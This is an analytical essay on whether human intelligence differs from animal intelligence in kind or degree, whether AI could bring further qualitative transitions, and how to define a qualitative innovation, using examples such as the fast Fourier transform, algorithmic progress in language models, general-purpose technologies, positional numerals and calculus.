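A scaled-up brain could still work in a new way. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that human and animal minds differ in kind, whereas Darwin thought they differed only in degree. They accepted that many animals notice when things look alike, but argued that only people reason about the roles that things play in a relation, whatever the things look like. People can see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, although dogs don't look like birds. They found the same gap in tool use, social reasoning and several other areas, and thought that a single missing ability explained it in all of them.

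They also had explanations for apparent counterexamples. In one experiment, baboons learned to match one screen of identical icons with another, which seems to require a concept of sameness. But they did worse when the screens had fewer icons. That suggests the baboons were responding to how varied each screen looked, because a concept of sameness should work just as well with two icons as with sixteen.

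*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) calls such theories "silver bullets" and argues instead that people can simply store more information and move it around the brain faster. The human advantage shows up even on tasks for which evolution seems unlikely to have given us a special module, such as learning to pick the odd one out of three wooden objects. Monkeys needed 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy and chimpanzees needed 2,208, whereas children aged three to five needed 203 and six-year-olds needed 96. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials.

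Cantlon and Piantadosi's account also explains how a difference in degree could become a difference in kind. Someone who can remember only the first three items of the sequence ABAB can't see that AB repeats, because the second AB is still incomplete. They tested this idea with a computer model that looks for short rules to describe sequences. When a sequence was very short, no rule was shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise it. Patterns became detectable once the model could handle more than four or five items. Cantlon and Piantadosi give a similar reason for thinking that an analogy, which relates four things, requires a memory for at least four. Baboons repeat sequences of taps consistently above chance only up to about four items, while people manage six.

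They also cite a theorem about computers with very little memory. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of its input, it can recognise only the simplest patterns. It can't, for example, check whether a long string of brackets is properly nested. The theorem shows that a small quantitative change can make a sharp difference, but it applies less directly to animals than the ABAB example does, because it concerns memory that grows with the input, which no animal's brain has.

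The evidence on language fits their account fairly well. In one study, a child and a bonobo grew up with similar exposure to spoken English and to a keyboard of symbols. During nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood far more than he produced. He could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", which tests grammar because only the word order differs. But he had trouble with requests like "give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which mostly burden memory. Limited memory therefore explains his errors better than a lack of grammar does, though this evidence comes from only one bonobo.

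Chimpanzees trained in symbols for "same" and "different" can match relations between relations, and some crows can do so with shapes, colours and sizes. Penn and colleagues could reply that passing a matching test isn't the same as understanding roles. But as more animals pass, the claim of a difference in kind depends more on arguing that the tests don't really measure relational reasoning. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon said that Darwin was right about a difference of degree, with the "twist" that it leads to differences in kind.

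An older study produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with the capacity account. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The tasks covered the physical world (space, quantities and causes) and the social world (learning from others, communicating, and understanding what others see and intend). Testing took three to five hours for each participant.

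| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

The chimpanzees even did better than the children at adding quantities and at using a stick to fetch a reward. If humans simply had more of every cognitive ability, the children should have done better on both the physical and the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans develop social skills for absorbing culture early, and then use these skills to develop their other abilities.

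The study has some weaknesses. The apes had to read the gestures and gaze of another species, humans. Their average ages were six and ten, so the physical tasks compared toddlers with much older animals. The study tested social learning with a single task of three trials. Age at testing matters too, as Wobber and colleagues (2014) noted when they designed a similar comparison of 14 tasks. Abilities that appear in the first months of life are much more alike in humans and other apes than those that appear later. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that apes can match children up to the age of about three, and that children then move ahead because their capacity keeps growing. They also argue that learning from someone else is more demanding than learning alone, because the teacher sets the pace. That may be true, but it doesn't easily explain why the children were already so far ahead on every social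 scale at two and a half, when their capacity for physical problems looked no greater than a chimpanzee's.

MacLean (2016) reviewed the evidence and concluded that human thinking depends on abilities and motivations working together, and that a change to any one cognitive system is unlikely to account for it. This seems the safest reading for now. It counts against theories that attribute everything to one new module, and it supports Cannell's claim that the brain has no special new feature. But if Cantlon and Piantadosi are even partly right that more capacity made new patterns visible to our ancestors, the claim also implies something Cannell wouldn't welcome, that a larger mind might find patterns no person can hold in memory long enough to notice. Human capacity is limited enough that most people can't follow the grammatical sentence "the senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed".

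### How knowledge came to accumulate

Cannell's post says that brains scaled up, and makes the stronger claim that people without culture and knowledge aren't much smarter than apes. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) largely agree. They reject what they call the "myth of the heroic brain" and argue that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities over generations. Calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection were each invented independently by more than one person, which suggests that the ingredients were already circulating and that no single genius was essential.

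Nobody can ethically test this by raising children without a culture. The reverse experiment, raising apes in a human culture, suggests that culture isn't sufficient, since the bonobo with the keyboard didn't learn to talk as a child does. Other apes do pass on some behaviour, but they seem to pass on only simple things. In a study with a puzzle box, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions from others, but only children aged three and four copied the three-stage ones. If each generation can copy only simple solutions, nobody can build on complicated ones, so a modest difference in the ability to copy could determine whether a species' knowledge accumulates.

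The brain and culture may also have developed together, rather than the brain first and language afterwards. Henrich and Muthukrishna estimate that our ancestors gained about 56 billion neurons over roughly two million years, and argue that evolution favoured the extra neurons because they helped people learn from one another. Herculano-Houzel connects the growth to cooking. Sixty billion more neurons need about 360 more kilocalories a day, which a great ape would struggle to get from raw food. People learn to control fire from others. If these accounts are right, the transition was a feedback loop between culture and brain growth that lasted two million years. It may look like a single step only because the intermediate species are extinct.

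In the comments on the post, a defender of Cannell's argument explained its next claim, about growth, in terms of training data. An animal learns from about a billion seconds of its own experience (some 32 years), which is lost when it dies. After the transition, each new mind also learns from a compressed summary of earlier minds' experience, so the available training data grows with the connected population over time. The defender called this "a radical shift" to a new scaling equation and contrasted it with a larger skull, which would bring diminishing returns because one lifetime provides limited data.

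There is decent evidence that population matters in this way. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a study by Winkler and colleagues that combined US patents with census records from 1880 to 1940. More populous counties produced more innovations per person, and the effect was stronger in counties with a greater variety of surnames, a rough measure of diverse backgrounds. People with the same surname produced more patents if they lived in more diverse counties. To check whether this was more than a correlation, the researchers looked at immigration driven by accidents such as famines abroad and railway routes.

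Connectedness matters as well as population size. If everyone is too closely connected, one adequate solution can spread before anyone has developed a better one. For example, electric cars made up more than a third of American production in 1900, but Ford's cheap Model T of 1908 displaced them for about a century. This matters for AI because a system that runs as a million copies has a large population but very little diversity. A participant in the thread described digital minds as "many instances of a few minds".

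### Is there another step?

Cannell's weakest claim is that no further step exists. The post supports it with two distinctions that look all-or-nothing. Computers are either universal or not, and networks either share what they have learned before they die or lose it. According to a reply in the thread, "there are not ever more levels to that" in either case.

The claim about universality is correct for computers with unlimited time and memory, but there are many levels of ability among systems with limits. Cantlon and Piantadosi mention the space hierarchy theorem, which proves that computers with more memory (as a function of input size) can solve more problems. Roughly speaking, there is no highest level. Enough extra memory lets a memory-limited machine solve new problems, whereas a second tape doesn't do this for a Turing machine. The transformer results are similar. A brain also has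 limited time and memory, so its universality in principle doesn't show that it has reached the last level that matters in practice.

A commenter raised a different objection to the claim about sharing, which is that people share only a small part of what they know. When a great scientist, engineer or manager dies, much of their intuition and skill is lost because language can't convey it. The commenter suspected that human language is just barely good enough for knowledge to have started accumulating.

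A rough formula shows what is at stake:

experience available to a new mind ≈ its own lifetime + *f* × (earlier lifetimes in the connected population)

Here *f* is the fraction of each life's experience that reaches later generations. The size of the population matters only when *f* is above zero, and the move from zero to above zero is the change Cannell has in mind. But *f* can keep growing after that. With about 100 billion past lives to draw on, a newcomer gets the equivalent of 100 earlier lifetimes if a billionth of each life gets through, and 100,000 if a millionth does. These fractions are only illustrations, and real lives overlap a great deal, so they don't add up this neatly. Still, much better sharing could add far more than the first step from no sharing to some.

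The defender of Cannell's view conceded that the cultural transition was "obviously graded", with early language, writing, printing and the internet as stages. But the defender argued that most of it would be over by the time human-level AI arrived, because people have already written down much of their most important knowledge. This is plausible for physics but less so for running a laboratory. It also replaces a claim about a difference in kind with an estimate of how much knowledge remains unwritten.

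Participants proposed several further thresholds:

- **Copying a mind.** A copy has all of the original's skills, including those that nobody can put into words. A defender replied that the most efficient brain-like hardware may make this difficult, because its memory is part of its circuits. Another participant thought that a few hundred engineers could solve that within a few years, for instance by training a second system to reproduce the first one's outputs.
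- **Merging minds.** The commenter who raised the limits of language thought that this would go far beyond copying. It is also the closest to what Turchin expected.
- **Adding capacity to a trained brain.** A person's brain eventually fills up or stops improving with practice. One participant imagined enlarging it at that point, or rewiring half of the visual cortex for mathematics, and thought that this could turn someone of below-average intelligence into an impressive mathematician.
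- **Inspecting and rewriting oneself.** A mind that could read its own workings could copy a piece of them, change it, and test both versions inside the whole system to see which did better.

Some of these are already routine for AI. Developers run huge numbers of copies of the same model. OpenAI enlarged the network of its Dota 2 player partway through training, a procedure it called "surgery" and described in 2019. The enlarged player improved, but it didn't become a new kind of mind. One case can't show that adding capacity never matters, particularly since the network was small and knew only one game. But it suggests that a change no animal can undergo can be an ordinary upgrade for a machine. Copying seems more important, because it passes nearly all of a trained system's skill to the next system instead of a tiny fraction.

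History gives another reason to doubt that there was only one step. A commenter pointed out that our ancestors had fire, stone tools and probably language for a very long time before farming began, and that a few new ideas in Renaissance Europe later put the world on a different growth path. The commenter's figure of "literally millions of years" for language is much longer than many researchers would accept. If a transition is defined as a change in how fast ability grows, there is a good case that farming and industry both qualify. The response was that these improvements took place outside human brains, which is true, but so did most of what language did.

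### Does depending on the first transition make later ones lesser?

A participant sympathetic to Cannell tried to defend the distinction by counting every innovation that depends on the original transition as part of the accumulation of culture. On this view, the transition gave humanity a "meta-ability", an ability to acquire new abilities. Later innovations add particular abilities, some of them very valuable, but there may be no further meta-ability to gain. AI would speed up the accumulation of culture without causing another such transition.

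The critic saw no real distinction. A larger skull would also help people invent new abilities faster, and a mathematical idea helps with many later searches for new ones, so both also act on the meta-level. The critic thought several of the proposals were as much a change from nothing to something as culture had been.

The critic's argument seems stronger. Later steps do depend on the first, but dependence is too common to mark a difference in kind. Culture depends on individual learning, which evolved long before it, and learning depends on nerve cells. If a change that depended on an earlier transition were only an instance of it, culture would be an instance of learning, and only the origin of life would count as a transition. Turchin's scheme avoids this problem because each transition in it requires the one below and still counts as a transition.

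The first step differs from later ones because it took the effect of population on knowledge from almost nothing to something, which can happen only once. Part of the gap between chimpanzees and people came from starting near zero, which is a good reason not to use that gap to forecast the gap between people and AI. But we can't infer from this how large later steps can be. Nor can we infer it from the claim that nobody will ever leave the era of accumulating culture, unless we first define what leaving it would involve. If copying and merging minds would still count as accumulating culture, the claim is true by definition, and the next increase could still be small or enormous.

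## Innovations defined by what they make possible

Under the unlocking definition, whether an innovation is a qualitative gain depends on how much else it makes possible. It doesn't have to be the first of its kind, and there can be any number of such gains. Yudkowsky gave a version of this idea well before the 2023 thread, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), a post from a long public argument with the economist Robin Hanson about how abruptly AI might improve.

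### Insight, cascade and cycle

The post describes several ways steady effort can produce sudden progress. One is insight, which Yudkowsky defined as a piece of knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems". For contrast, he imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things because it helps them survive, and later a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers. They keep collecting special cases until these cover almost everything they meet, but they never evolve general addition, which would have covered all the cases at once.

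A cascade is a series in which one advance leads to a different one. In Yudkowsky's example, farming kept people in one place, which made trade regular. Trade led to records of debts, which led to writing. Each step made the next one easier, but somebody still had to invent writing. By contrast, a creature that understands addition needs no further invention to add 6 to an odd number.

In a cycle, the same step repeats and its output becomes the next input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies away if each split causes 0.9994 further splits on average, but keeps growing if each causes 1.0006, roughly a tenth of a per cent more. Fermi let the reactor run at 1.0006 for 28 minutes. Its activity doubled every two minutes,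 so it grew about 16,000-fold.

Insights often start cascades, but Yudkowsky thought they don't form cycles. Nobody can repeat Newton's steps and get a second calculus twice as powerful. Every insight has to be new, so we can't use a single number, like the reactor's 1.0006, to predict how much the next one will be worth. A reader of the post similarly complained that Fermi had a physical model that predicted when the reaction would start, whereas Yudkowsky hadn't offered a model that could produce any numbers.

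### An insight without a mind

Evolution produced a similar innovation, without understanding anything, in the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. The ribosome reads a genetic message three letters at a time and links amino acids together in the order it specifies. Yudkowsky pointed out that when the ribosome evolved, it could make a far wider range of proteins than it was making. A new protein requires only a new message, not new machinery. With 20 standard amino acids, even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Evolution has tried only a minute fraction of them, but trying each one takes few resources.

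A commenter suggested the Hox genes, which control the layout of an animal's body, as another case. They let legs evolve as a module, so the length of all six of an insect's legs can change together instead of each leg changing separately.

Yudkowsky thought that the best human insights go further than the ribosome. Evolution still has to search for useful proteins, whereas a person with a powerful enough insight can apply it to a problem and get the answer almost directly. Still, the ribosome makes a huge range of later solutions easier to find, so it meets the definition. The definition therefore covers things that nobody would call intelligent. Such an innovation is a gain in intelligence only if it improves something that thinks.

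### Stating the definition formally

The commenter in the 2023 thread who doubted that culture was a unique transition described such innovations as unlocking further abilities. The commenter also distinguished an improvement's size from its breadth. An improvement can be large and broad, large and narrow, or small and broad.

Yudkowsky wrote about reducing the resources needed to solve problems, and the commenter wrote about new abilities. These amount to much the same thing when a system's resources are limited, because the system can solve a new problem once the resources needed fall below its limit.

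We can write this down. Let *R*(*S*, *B*) be the reach of a system *S*, meaning the set of problems it can solve within a budget of *B* steps of computation. Let *S*⁺ be the same system with the innovation added. Then:

unlocked problems = those in *R*(*S*⁺, *B*) but not in *R*(*S*, *B*)

The innovation is qualitative if this set is large and varied.

Keeping the budget fixed is important because it excludes faster hardware, which gives a system more steps without changing how well it uses them. It also limits which later inventions we can credit to an earlier one. Roughly six thousand years passed between the first farms and the first writing, so farming made writing reachable only for someone with a very long time to work. Without a limit, we would credit fire with almost every invention since the Stone Age. Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach addresses the same issue.

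The definition is still too broad. Suppose a programming trick cuts the steps in every calculation to a tenth. The system can now solve problems it couldn't before, but the old software could have solved exactly the same ones with ten times the budget, so *R*(*S*⁺, *B*) = *R*(*S*, 10*B*). This looks like a quantitative gain, even though it comes from software.

A strict version would exclude such cases by counting an innovation as qualitative only if no fixed multiple of the budget can match it. For every number *c*, there must be some budget *B* at which the improved system solves a problem that the old one can't solve with *cB* steps. A constant speed-up fails this test. An innovation usually passes by changing how quickly the number of steps needed grows as problems get bigger.

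### The fast Fourier transform

A digital recording of a piano chord is a long list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at one moment. The Fourier transform turns that list into the strengths of the pure tones that make up the sound. For a list of *n* numbers, *x*₀ to *x*ₙ₋₁, it produces *n* results:

*X*ₖ = Σⱼ *x*ⱼ e^(−2πi*jk*/*n*), for *k* = 0, 1, …, *n* − 1

Each result combines all *n* numbers, so calculating all of them directly takes about *n* × *n* = *n*² steps.

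In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a much cheaper method, now known as the fast Fourier transform. It works like this:

1. Split the list into its even-numbered and odd-numbered entries.
2. Transform each half separately. This takes 2 × (*n*/2)² = *n*²/2 steps, half the original work.
3. Combine the two sets of results, which takes only about *n* more steps, because each half-length result helps to produce two of the full-length ones.
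4. Use the same trick on the halves, then on the quarters, and so on until each list has one entry.

Halving a list of *n* entries down to single entries takes log₂ *n* rounds, and each round costs about *n* steps. The total is therefore about *n* log₂ *n*. (These figures ignore constant factors, such as how many multiplications make up a "step".)

For 1,024 numbers, or about a fortieth of a second of CD-quality sound, the number of steps falls from 1,048,576 to 10,240, a factor of about 102. For 1,048,576 numbers, or about 24 seconds of sound, it falls from 1.1 trillion to 21 million, a factor of about 52,429. For *n* numbers the factor is *n*/log₂ *n*, which grows without limit as *n* increases.

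The rate of growth also limits how large a problem a computer can finish in a given time. *Growth Rates* (Bloch, 2001) has tables of this limit for various rates. The table below gives it for a machine with time for a billion steps, and for faster machines given the same time.

| | Longest list, direct method | Longest list, fast method |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine | about 32,000 | about 40 million |
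| 10 times faster | 100,000 | about 350 million |
| 100 times faster | about 316,000 | about 3 billion |

To transform a list of 40 million numbers, a machine a hundred times faster using the direct method would still take far longer than the original machine using the fast Fourier transform. It would have to be about 1.6 million times faster than the original to finish in the same time, and faster still for a longer list. The fast Fourier transform therefore passes the strict test.

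The fast method also makes extra speed more valuable. In the same time, a tenfold faster machine can handle a list only about 3.2 times longer with the direct method, but nearly nine times longer with the fast one. This matters because, as the OpenDSA textbook section *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?* points out, most people who get a faster computer run a bigger problem rather than the same problem more quickly.

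The transform is also a step in many calculations, such as multiplying very long numbers, producing images from MRI scans and sending data over wifi. The innovation reduced the computation needed for all of these too, so it fits the looser definition as well as the strict one.

### The strict test applied to AI training

The same test works on methods for training AI systems. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compares old and new methods by how much computing they need. If the old method takes *C* operations to train a model and the new method takes *C*/*f*(*C*) to train an equally good one, *f*(*C*) measures the gain. The new method is a constant speed-up if *f* is always 2, but if *f* keeps rising with *C*, no fixed multiple of the old method's computing will keep matching the new method.

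Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, changing one component at a time. Most improvements to transformers since 2017 gave roughly constant speed-ups, each usually less than twofold. The advantage of the original switch to transformers grew with scale. An LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, needed about 8 times as much computing to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. According to the researchers' fitted curves, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's computing budget grows tenfold, and would be about 350 times at the computing budgets of notable models in 2023.

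That last figure is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than commercial models have. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in the curves. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a combined gain of 3,360 times from the innovations they considered, but if the difference in slope between the LSTM and transformer curves were a quarter smaller or larger, that total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. The evidence that the advantage grows with scale is fairly good, but the size of the advantage at the largest scales is quite uncertain.

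Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts many past improvements in language models as scale-dependent in this sense, and says they could be an argument for or against an intelligence explosion.

### Which problems count?

The definition requires the set of unlocked problems to be large, but it provides no way of counting them. The fast Fourier transform, for example, can be counted as unlocking one problem, transforming long lists, or about 40 million, one for each new length.

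Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson faced this difficulty in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), their survey of the history of algorithms. They grouped algorithms into families that solve the same problem, but noted that anyone could create an infinite number of families by treating special cases separately. They settled on 113 families that were discussed in at least one of 57 textbooks. This is sensible, but it makes the count depend on what textbook authors find important.

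If an improved system can solve everything the old one could and more, its reach has grown, and we can tell this without counting problems. But to say that one innovation made more possible than another in a different field, someone has to decide how much each problem matters. Listing the problems in advance would stop people from choosing ones that suit their favourite innovation. However, a list made in 1800 would not have included designing a computer chip, and a list made today would also leave out problems nobody has thought of yet, which may be the most important ones.

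### Dependence on the budget

Carl Friedrich Gauss devised a form of the fast Fourier transform around 1805, while working out the orbit of an asteroid from 12 data points. For a list that short, his method cuts the arithmetic to about a third. That helps someone calculating by hand, but it hardly looks like a new kind of thinking. The idea became very valuable only once computers could handle long lists.

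Sherry and Thompson found the same pattern across the field. For problems with a thousand items, only 18% of algorithm families had improved faster than computer hardware, compared with 30% for a million items and 43% for a billion. Better algorithms for finding the closest match to a given item in a collection reduced the computation needed by a factor of 15 for a hundred items and about four million for a hundred million. By the looser definition, an innovation that is trivial for a user with a small problem can therefore be qualitative for a user with a large one.

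The strict version avoids this by considering the trend across all budgets, but it has the drawback of including methods that nobody can use. Since 1990, computer scientists have known ways to multiply large tables of numbers in which the number of steps grows unusually slowly as the tables get larger. As far as Sherry and Thompson knew, nobody had ever used these methods, because their constant factors are so huge that they would save time only on impossibly large tables. Such cases seem to be rare, since constant factors had hardly changed on average in the 65% of families that Sherry and Thompson could check.

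The strict version also excludes any constant speed-up, however large. Making every calculation a million times faster would transform science and still fail the test. The strict version therefore identifies what kind of gain an innovation is, while its importance has to be judged separately, by comparing reach at a level of computing resources that somebody actually has. The fast Fourier transform does well on both tests, which makes it a better example of a qualitative innovation than either test alone would show.

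### Dependence on what people already know

How much an innovation extends reach also depends on which earlier methods it is compared with. One family in Sherry and Thompson's survey concerns binary search trees, which arrange items so that a computer can find any of them through a series of either-or comparisons. The best tree puts the items that people look up most often near the top. The obvious way to find that tree takes exponentially more steps as the number of items, *n*, grows. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method that takes about *n*³ steps, and Hu and Tucker published one that takes about *n* log *n*.

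If we ignore constant factors and assume that each added item doubles the number of steps the obvious method needs, a billion steps are enough for about 30 items with that method, 1,000 with Knuth's, and about 40 million with Hu and Tucker's. But if Hu and Tucker had published first, Knuth's method would not have let anyone handle more items, although the idea would have been exactly the same. General addition would be similarly useless to Yudkowsky's creatures once their special cases covered everything they encountered.

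Gundlach and colleagues describe a version of this problem that affects measurements of progress in AI. In a mixture-of-experts design, only part of a network is active at a time, which makes training a transformer roughly twice as efficient at any scale. If a developer trained a series of larger and larger models with this design, their efficiency would seem to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but would stay at roughly twice that of ordinary transformers. Any claim that an innovation is qualitative should therefore name the alternative it is being compared with.

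### Sharing the credit

Many problems can be solved only by combining several innovations. Suppose someone in the 1960s wants to compute the Fourier transform of 24 seconds of CD-quality sound within an hour. A computer that performs 100,000 steps a second would need about four months with the direct method. A person using the fast Fourier transform by hand, at one step every ten seconds, would need more than six years of nonstop work. The computer would need about three and a half minutes with the fast Fourier transform.

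The task would take far longer than an hour if either innovation were missing, so neither one alone unlocked the problem. If each gets credit for everything that would be lost without it, both get full credit, and the total is twice what they achieved together. The Shapley value, a standard tool from game theory, averages each innovation's contribution over every order in which they could have arrived. Here it would give each half the credit. That division is fair, but it doesn't show that one innovation was a faster machine and the other a better idea.

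Innovations can also overlap, so their combined gain is smaller than their separate gains suggest. If the individual gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments multiplied, a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at small scale, but the measured figure was 7.9.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists have had many of the same arguments about steam power, electricity and computers. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology in an influential 1995 paper. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, reviews the disputes that followed. It defines a general-purpose technology as one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that enables many further inventions. It puts calculus in a separate category of "general purpose principles",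 which help people develop many technologies.

To estimate how general electricity is, they imagine taking it away, letting everyone switch to the next best alternative, and counting the technologies that disappear. This test is very close to the unlocking definition. Semaphore and a fast postal service could stand in for the telephone, but the internet would have no substitute. Allowing for substitutes also helps answer the economic historian Alexander Field's objection that a felt-tipped pen can be "general-purpose" too. The pen doesn't qualify because people could easily write with something else.

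Bekar and colleagues accept that being a general-purpose technology is a matter of degree. The electronic computer clearly wasn't one in 1950 and clearly was in 1990, but there is no obvious point at which it became one. Scholars who use strict criteria recognise only two or three since the industrial revolution, while others find a handful in every period.

It has been just as hard to agree on which invention deserves credit for electricity. Earlier work, including some by Bekar and colleagues, emphasised the dynamo, a type of generator. Field replied that engineers had been developing dynamos for decades, and credited the steam turbine with making commercial electricity possible. Bekar and colleagues now say that the technology is the whole body of knowledge about generating and distributing power, and that no single invention was critical. This is probably right as history. But if the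 same is true of advances in thinking, we may be able to say that a body of ideas was a qualitative gain without knowing which idea was responsible.

Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tried to measure generality by how widely later patents cite earlier ones. Electricity patents scored lower than chemical patents, and they concluded that electricity didn't fit the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues object that the inventor of a washing machine has no reason to cite a patent on electricity, and that people mention a technology less as it becomes more common. The objection is convincing, and it applies to measuring any fundamental idea by how often people acknowledge it. But Bekar and colleagues also argue that evidence can prove that a technology belongs in the category, while a lack of evidence rarely proves that it doesn't, which makes their own classification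 difficult to test.

### Recognition in hindsight

The largest effects of an innovation often arrive late. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised productivity only after 1830 (cited in IMF, 2025). At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to make much difference, and workers had to move into factories before the rest of the economy could benefit.

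People do sometimes recognise the potential early. According to Bekar and colleagues, it was clear early on that biotechnology could become a general-purpose technology. Hydrogen fuel cells also seemed to have this potential, but engineers hadn't made them efficient enough for widespread use. A technology can even succeed without an obvious jump in the economic statistics. Lasers are now used everywhere from shops to observatories, but they caused little disruption because they fitted into the economy as it was.

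None of this makes the unlocking definition wrong. The ribosome could already make an immense range of proteins before any of them existed, whether or not anyone noticed. The delay does make the definition harder to use for prediction. In AI research, a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. In 2022, researchers found a better way to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. By Gundlach and colleagues' calculations, the old and new recipes perform almost equally well at the scales where the old one was tested, and the new one does clearly better only at larger scales. Some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better, and a laboratory that could afford to test its ideas only on small models would discard them.

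## Mathematical ideas as test cases

The fast Fourier transform speeds up a single calculation, although many fields use it. Other mathematical ideas are much broader, and people often name them first when asked for examples of better thinking. In 2014, to make "quality" more precise, a member of the reading group on Bostrom's book listed historical advances that most people would accept as improvements in the quality of intelligence. The list included the number zero, set theory, calculus, Bayes' rule, matrix theory and procedural programming languages. The member was undecided about others, such as the law of gravity, the periodic table, general relativity, the discovery of DNA and the transistor.

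The member was inclined to think the line between the two lists somewhat arbitrary. One defense of it is that the first list contains ways of reasoning and the second contains facts about the world. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky similarly treats calculus "apart from gravity" as a model of insight. Newton used calculus and gravity together to explain how planets move, but calculus also describes how a cup of coffee cools, where gravity hardly matters.

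This defence works for some items and not for others. The transistor is a device, not a fact or a way of reasoning, and it made computing faster and cheaper, which is mostly a quantitative gain. The periodic table is a fact about chemistry, but chemists also reason with it, and Dmitri Mendeleev used the gaps in his version to predict undiscovered elements. If an advance matters for how much else it makes reachable, as in the unlocking definition, DNA probably belongs above several items on the first list.

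The member also hesitated over Newton's method for solving equations. To find the square root of 2, the method starts from a guess and repeatedly averages the guess with 2 divided by the guess. Starting from 1.5, three rounds give 1.41421356237, which is correct to 11 decimal places. The member counted the method as a gain in quality, but wasn't sure whether using computers to apply it to vast numbers of functions was a gain in quality or quantity. Under the definitions used here, that use of computers is a quantitative gain, while the method is a qualitative one.

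So the lists roughly separate general from specialised reasoning. The general ideas apply more broadly, but that doesn't show that only they improve thinking. Two of the general ideas are simple enough to examine in detail.

### Positional numerals

In a positional system, a digit's value depends on its place, so the 3 in 347 means three hundred. Zero keeps the other digits in their places. Without it, 307 would look like 37.

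Suppose someone has to multiply 4,729 by 3,816 and can only make tally marks. They would draw 3,816 groups of 4,729 marks and count all 18,045,864. At one mark a second, this takes about 209 days without sleep. With positional numerals, the same person can multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other and add up the 16 small products in a few minutes. If both numbers have two more digits, the tally method takes about 10,000 times longer, while the number of small products rises from 16 to 36. No fixed increase in speed would make the tally method as fast as positional numerals for ever longer numbers.

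Roman numerals are a fairer comparison than tallies, and positional numerals gain much less over them. To multiply 47 by 36, a Roman could write XXXXVII and XXXVI and multiply every symbol in one by every symbol in the other, using rules such as "X times V is L". That takes 35 small products, compared with four for positional numerals. No decimal digit needs more than five Roman symbols (9 is VIIII), so the Roman method never needs more than 25 times as many products, provided people keep inventing symbols for larger numbers. By the strict test, a gain is qualitative only if no fixed multiple of the old method's resources could match the new method. Positional numerals are therefore a qualitative gain over tallies but only a constant speed-up over an extended Roman system.

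The advantage of place-value numerals over Roman numerals seems easy to underestimate. Extending the Roman system to larger numbers requires new multiplication rules for every new symbol, whereas a child who has learned the products of the ten digits never needs to learn another. The Roman rules follow a repeating pattern, but anyone who noticed it would be close to inventing place value. A Roman clerk would also probably have calculated on a counting board, whose columns for units, tens and hundreds already use place value.

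Much of the value of positional numerals came from what people could do with the same idea afterwards:

- Continuing the columns to the right of the units gives decimal fractions, so the rules for whole numbers also work for measurements.
- Using two digits instead of ten gives binary arithmetic, which a machine can do with switches that are either on or off.
- Replacing ten with an unknown number *x* turns 347, or 3 × 10² + 4 × 10 + 7, into 3*x*² + 4*x* + 7. Such expressions are central to algebra, and people add and multiply them by nearly the same column rules.

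### Calculus

Calculus deals with rates of change and the totals that build up from them. A standard problem is to find the area under the curve *y* = *x*² between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1.

Without calculus, one can estimate the area by cutting the region into thin upright strips, treating each as a rectangle and adding up their areas. If each rectangle is as tall as the curve at the strip's right-hand edge, ten strips give 0.385 and a thousand give about 0.33383. Using ten times as many strips reduces the error to about a tenth, so each further correct digit takes about ten times as much work.

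Someone clever can do better. The strips' total area depends on the sum 1² + 2² + … + *n*², which equals *n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/6. With *n* strips, the total is therefore

(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1) / (6*n*²)

and this gets as close as one likes to 1/3 as *n* grows. The exact area is 1/3. Archimedes found the area of a piece of a parabola by a related argument, roughly 1,900 years before Newton, so the problem was never beyond people who lacked calculus. But the trick depends on a formula for adding squares. The curve *y* = *x*³ needs a formula for adding cubes, *y* = *x*¹⁰ needs one for tenth powers, and somebody has to discover each of them.

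With calculus, one imagines moving the region's right-hand edge slowly outwards. When the edge is at *x*, the curve there is *x*² high, so the area is growing at a rate of *x*². The quantity that grows at that rate is *x*³/3, which is 1/3 at *x* = 1. For the tenth power, the same rule gives *x*¹¹/11, so a school student can find that the area is 1/11 in a few seconds.

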